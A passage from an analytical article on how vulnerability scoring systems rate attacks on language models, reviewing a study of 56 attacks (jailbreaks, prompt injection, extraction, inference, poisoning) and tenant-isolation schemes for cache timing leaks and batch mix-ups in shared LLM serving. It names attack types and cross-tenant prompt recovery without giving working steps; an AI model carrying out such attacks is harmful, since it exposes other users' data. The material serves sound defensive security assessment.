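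EPSS also works from CVE records, so a hosted flaw that a provider finds and fixes without publishing a record gets no EPSS score.

The low estimate for the timing leak may well be right, since criminals have easier ways to steal data. But if nobody outside the provider could have seen an attack, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place. The estimate also does not vary between installations, so a private server and a shared one without salts have the same score.

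### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. It covers eight attacks of each of seven types: jailbreaks (which get a model to break its safety rules) with access to the model's internals, jailbreaks without that access, prompt injection, evasion of text classifiers, extraction of models or data, inference about training data, and poisoning.

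They scored every attack with four systems: CVSS v3.1, the supplier's version of SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact, using 15 ratings that include harm to finances, reputation and privacy.

Unlike CVSS, DREAD rates the number of people affected. If a leak grew from a few tenants to a whole service, that rating could rise from 1 to 10 and add 1.8 points to the average.

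Three systems based on language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) proposed the ratings. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the reasoning, questioned apparent mistakes and averaged the results. They then measured how much each rating varied among attacks of the same type. For numbers, they used the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories, they used entropy, where p is the share of attacks with each value:

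```
CV = standard deviation / mean
     Reproducibility of eight jailbreaks: 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6, 9
     CV = 1.32 / 7.5 = 17.6 percent

H  = − sum of p × log2(p)
     Attack Complexity of eight inference attacks: 6 Low, 2 High
     H = −(0.75 × log2 0.75 + 0.25 × log2 0.25) = 0.81
```

Entropy is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value and 1 if they split evenly between two values. Most ratings varied little:

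| System | Ratings with little variation | Ratings with more variation |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage, with a CV below 10 percent in five of seven types | Reproducibility, with a CV of 17.6 percent for jailbreaks with access to the model and 21.1 percent for prompt injection |
| CVSS v3.1 | Attack Vector, which was Network for 55 of 56 attacks | Attack Complexity |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Skill Level, with a CV below 10 percent in most types | Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability |
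| SSVC | Exploitation, which was proof of concept for 53 of 56 attacks | Technical Impact and Public-Safety Impact, slightly |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for such attacks. Low variation in the ratings doesn't prove this, because eight attacks that all reveal whether a record was in the training data should have similar confidentiality ratings. High variation wouldn't show that a system works either, since random ratings would also vary a great deal. A stronger test would compare the scores with measured harm or an independent expert ranking.

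The SSVC decisions provide a better argument. Of the 24 attacks in three of the types (jailbreaks with access to the model, inference and poisoning), 19 were rated Immediate, the most urgent decision. A supplier could hardly use these ratings to decide what to fix first. Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees had a similar problem, with 13 of 15 branches scored 7.5.

The scoring method may also have affected the variation. Averaging three ratings and rounding the result removes some differences, but Mansour Bahar and Wazan also added some by asking GPT-4o for distinct evaluations when it gave two attacks identical scores. They checked the method on nine known CVE records and found the results "closely aligned" with the published ones. Seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched completely, but only one of the nine SSVC assessments did. The models may also have seen the published CVSS vectors in training.

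Some of the scores that Mansour Bahar and Wazan list don't match their own vectors. They score one jailbreak at 5.4, but its vector gives 3.7. NIST assigned the same vector to the redis-py flaw behind the ChatGPT exposure.

None of the seven types involves shared caches, batches or hardware, so the study doesn't directly test scores for leaks between tenants. The closest type is inference about training data, in which the attacker also confirms a guess. Six of the eight attacks of that type scored 8.6, while the vLLM timing leak scored 2.6. The scores differ only because of the values chosen for each. Mansour Bahar and Wazan assumed an easy attack that needs no account, a High loss of confidentiality and a changed Scope. They justify the Scope value by saying an attacker can use the information against other systems or users, but FIRST's definition requires the flaw itself to harm something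 under another security authority.

They suggest that future scoring systems account for an attack's success rate, including its cumulative success over several attempts. This would suit the timing leak, which does more harm the more often the attack is repeated.

### Severity schemes that start with the tenant

Several schemes for cloud services treat the boundary between tenants separately. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* describes steps for modeling and improving isolation. In *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps*, Wiz also considers isolation in services that use generative models, because these can contain data from many users. PEACH can help a provider find a weak boundary, but it is a design framework and doesn't rate the severity of a particular flaw.

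SecureHats' *The Piercing Index (PI)* presents a score from 0 to 10 for flaws in public clouds. The assessor first decides whether the flaw crosses between tenants, and the answer determines which of eight further questions apply. The vector therefore shows the tenant boundary, which a CVSS vector leaves out. *Piercing index update (PI 1.6.1)*, by labyrinthinesecurity, describes a later version that adds a question about whether the provider's logs can identify every customer who may have been affected. For the timing leak, the answer would probably be "no" or "only partly", because ordinary logs show who sent a prompt but not whose data a fast answer confirmed.

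Contributors to Open CVDB, a public database of cloud flaws, can submit either a Piercing Index rating or an estimated severity. The index has a weak empirical basis, since its author has adjusted the weights several times to account for newly disclosed flaws. It also rates flaws in a cloud provider's service, so a flaw in vLLM would need a separate rating for each provider that uses vLLM.

Microsoft has a scheme with clearer categories, which it announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) and uses to sort reports about its own products. The ratings are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The Input Extraction entry covers attacks that extract or reconstruct other users' inputs. Such a flaw is Important if the inputs are confidential and Low if they are general or public. The entry applies only if the attacker gets the information with sufficient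 accuracy and through the model itself, for example through its normal interface.

The timing leak fits fairly well, since the attacker sends ordinary prompts and times the answers. Microsoft's guidelines for online services put customer data in the most sensitive class, so recovering a clinic's prompt would be rated Important. Confirming a guess is harder to classify, because it doesn't extract or reconstruct anything. Microsoft has a separate entry for confirming guesses about training data, which it rates Moderate if the data is confidential. By analogy, Moderate is the best fit for confirming a patient's name on a quiet server. On a busy server the attack might not be accurate enough to count, but Microsoft doesn't say how accurate it must be.

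Microsoft treats the extraction of system prompts as out of scope, however sensitive they are, so stealing another tenant's system prompt could fall outside the scheme. The exclusion makes sense when a user gets a chatbot to reveal its own instructions, but it makes less sense when the law firm uses a shared cache to recover a competitor's prompt.

The batch mix-up would get a much higher rating. It leaks data through a programming error rather than inference, so Microsoft's ordinary rules for online services apply. One of their examples of a Critical flaw is a missing access control that "exposes sensitive data from another customer". GitHub gives the batch mix-up a CVSS score of 5.3, or Medium. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the need for a huge batch might lower Microsoft's rating, but the guidelines have no rule for how much.

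Under these guidelines, crossing a tenant boundary can by itself raise a flaw's severity. An injection flaw that gives an attacker more privileges is rated Important if it stays within one tenant and Critical if it reaches another. The table still doesn't account for the number of tenants exposed, and Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws the table doesn't cover as it sees fit.
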